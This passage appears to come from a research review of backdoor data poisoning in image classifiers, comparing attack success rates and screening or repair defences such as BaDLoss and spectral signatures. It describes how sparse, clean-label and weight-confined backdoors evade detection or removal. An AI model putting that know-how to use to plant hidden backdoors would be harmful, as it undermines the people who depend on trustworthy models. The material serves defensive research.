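With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked on most triggered images, and the detector did barely better than guessing. Detection was much easier with 20 images, but improved little after the attack began to succeed almost every time. On ImageNet, every effective backdoor was easy to detect.

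To measure resistance to removal, Lukas and Kerschbaum fine-tuned each model on clean images, pushing its internal features away from the original ones while keeping the weights close. They allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most two points. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model poisoned with ten images lowered accuracy by about one point, and repairing one poisoned with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. The trade-off is real but modest in this case, since the defender succeeded at both extremes.

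The pattern was clearer on ImageNet. When the defender had clean images equal to 1% of the training set, three dirty-label attacks still succeeded 20% to 48% of the time after repair, but the detector's AUC was at least 0.95 for all three. With 2.5%, the defender could reduce every attack's success rate to 5% or less. Across both datasets, the researchers found no poisoning attack that was hard both to detect and to remove. The repair results come from single runs, and the researchers made the ImageNet models by further training clean pre-trained networks on poisoned data.

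They also built an attack for an adversary who controls the training and can confine the backdoor to part of the weights. Its success rate was at least 75% after repair, even when the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set, and the detector's AUC was at most 0.66. The trigger came from an existing poisoning attack, and with poisoned data alone it gave an AUC of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet. Full access therefore hardly changed detection, but it made the backdoor much harder to remove, since the same repair cut the poisoning attack's success rate to 1% on both datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks also differ in their labels and in the amount of triggered data.

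### Several poisoners at once

Several adversaries may have poisoned a dataset collected from the web. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the images in total, and six on traffic signs, poisoning about 10%. Each attack on a dataset had a different target class. The networks learned all the backdoors to some degree and still had clean-image accuracy of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on traffic signs.

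A single-pixel trigger on traffic signs worked on 1% of images when it was the only attack, but on 93% when the training data also contained a patch attack in the same corner. The researchers suggest that training on the patch made the network more sensitive to that corner.

They also introduced a screening method, BaDLoss, that tracks how quickly the network learns each image. The defender trains the network for 30 rounds and records each image's loss after every round. BaDLoss compares the resulting loss curve with those of 250 images known to be clean, and scores the image by its average distance from the 50 most similar curves. It then removes the 40% of images with the highest scores. The method can catch poisoned images whether they are easier or harder to learn than clean ones.

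The next table gives the average attack success rate after the defender screens the data and retrains.

| Screening method | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, seven together | Traffic signs, one at a time | Traffic signs, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
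| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

The older methods did worse when attacks occurred together. Spectral signatures cut one blended pattern's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.9% when it was the only attack, but left it at 99.8% when it was combined with the other six. The extra backdoors may have changed the features that the network learned. Each attack had its own target, so the difference isn't simply due to different poisoned images being mixed under one label.

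Alex and colleagues attribute the failures to assumptions that no longer hold when several attacks are present. For example, Neural Cleanse's outlier test is unreliable when most classes are targets. But some failures didn't depend on the number of attacks. With spectral signatures as the defense, a simple patch still had an 88.6% success rate on CIFAR-10 even when it was the only attack.

BaDLoss worked much better against the combined attacks, but it discarded a lot of clean data. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10 discards 20,000 images, of which about 16,000 or more would be clean. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. Results on traffic signs were uneven, and Neural Cleanse, used as a screening method, did better there against single attacks, holding them to an average success rate of 9.7%. The researchers warn that BaDLoss may discard too many images from rare classes, and that an informed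 adversary could try to make poisoned images as easy to learn as clean ones.

### Clean-label and sparse poisoning

Screening may be less effective against adversaries who leave every label correct or alter only a handful of images. Correct labels remove an obvious clue, and a few poisoned images may not form a noticeable group.

Poisoning rates have fallen far enough to make this a serious objection. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest rates at which ten attacks exceed a 90% success rate. They include 10% for WaNet, 7% for BadNets, 0.4% for the clean-label attack LC, 0.05% for Narcissus and at most 0.01% for the paper's own attack. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10, these rates amount to 5,000, 3,500, 200, 25 and at most 5 images. The older attacks' figures can't be true minimums in every setting, because Lukas and Kerschbaum's patch attack reached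 99% with 20 images, or 0.04%. Rates have therefore fallen less than the list suggests, but very sparse poisoning clearly can work.

Clean-label poisoning is less effective than poisoning with false labels. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments, the apple patch reached a success rate of 69% with five falsely labelled images but needed 750 correctly labelled ones to reach 60%. A trigger designed using a separately trained model reached 98% with 500 correctly labelled images, so a more capable poisoner can avoid much of the loss in effectiveness.

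Correct labels don't reliably defeat screening either. PSBD found 84% to 99% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 10%. If that means 10% of the whole training set, the attack altered every image in CIFAR-10's target class. Khaddaj and colleagues' search for the strongest feature also disabled all four clean-label attacks it was tested on. However, BaDLoss did not reduce the success rate of a clean-label attack that added faint stripes. When it was the only attack, it succeeded 18.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 without screening and 19.9% with BaDLoss. On traffic signs, the rates were 57.0% and 60.7%.

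Sparse poisoning is a greater problem for methods that look for a group of poisoned images. When Narcissus was the only attack on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images, its success rate was 75.6% without screening, 33.9% after spectral signatures, 91.0% after activation clustering and 0.7% after BaDLoss. Removing 40% of the images at random would leave about 15 of the 25, so part of BaDLoss's reduction might have come from having fewer poisoned images rather than accurate detection. With all seven attacks present, Narcissus's success rate was 7.8% after BaDLoss and 94.7% after spectral signatures.

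Methods such as PSBD and BaDLoss score each image separately, so they don't need the poisoned images to form a large group. If such a method caught 95% of poisoned images and flagged 5% of clean ones, it would miss fewer than one poisoned image on average in a dataset that contained five. It is uncertain whether it could maintain those rates with so few poisoned images. The lowest poisoning rate in PSBD's main tests was 1%, a hundred times the highest rate that Feng and colleagues give for their attack. They rate the attack as resistant to detection, but their rating covers methods that look for triggered images when the model is in use, not methods that screen the training data.
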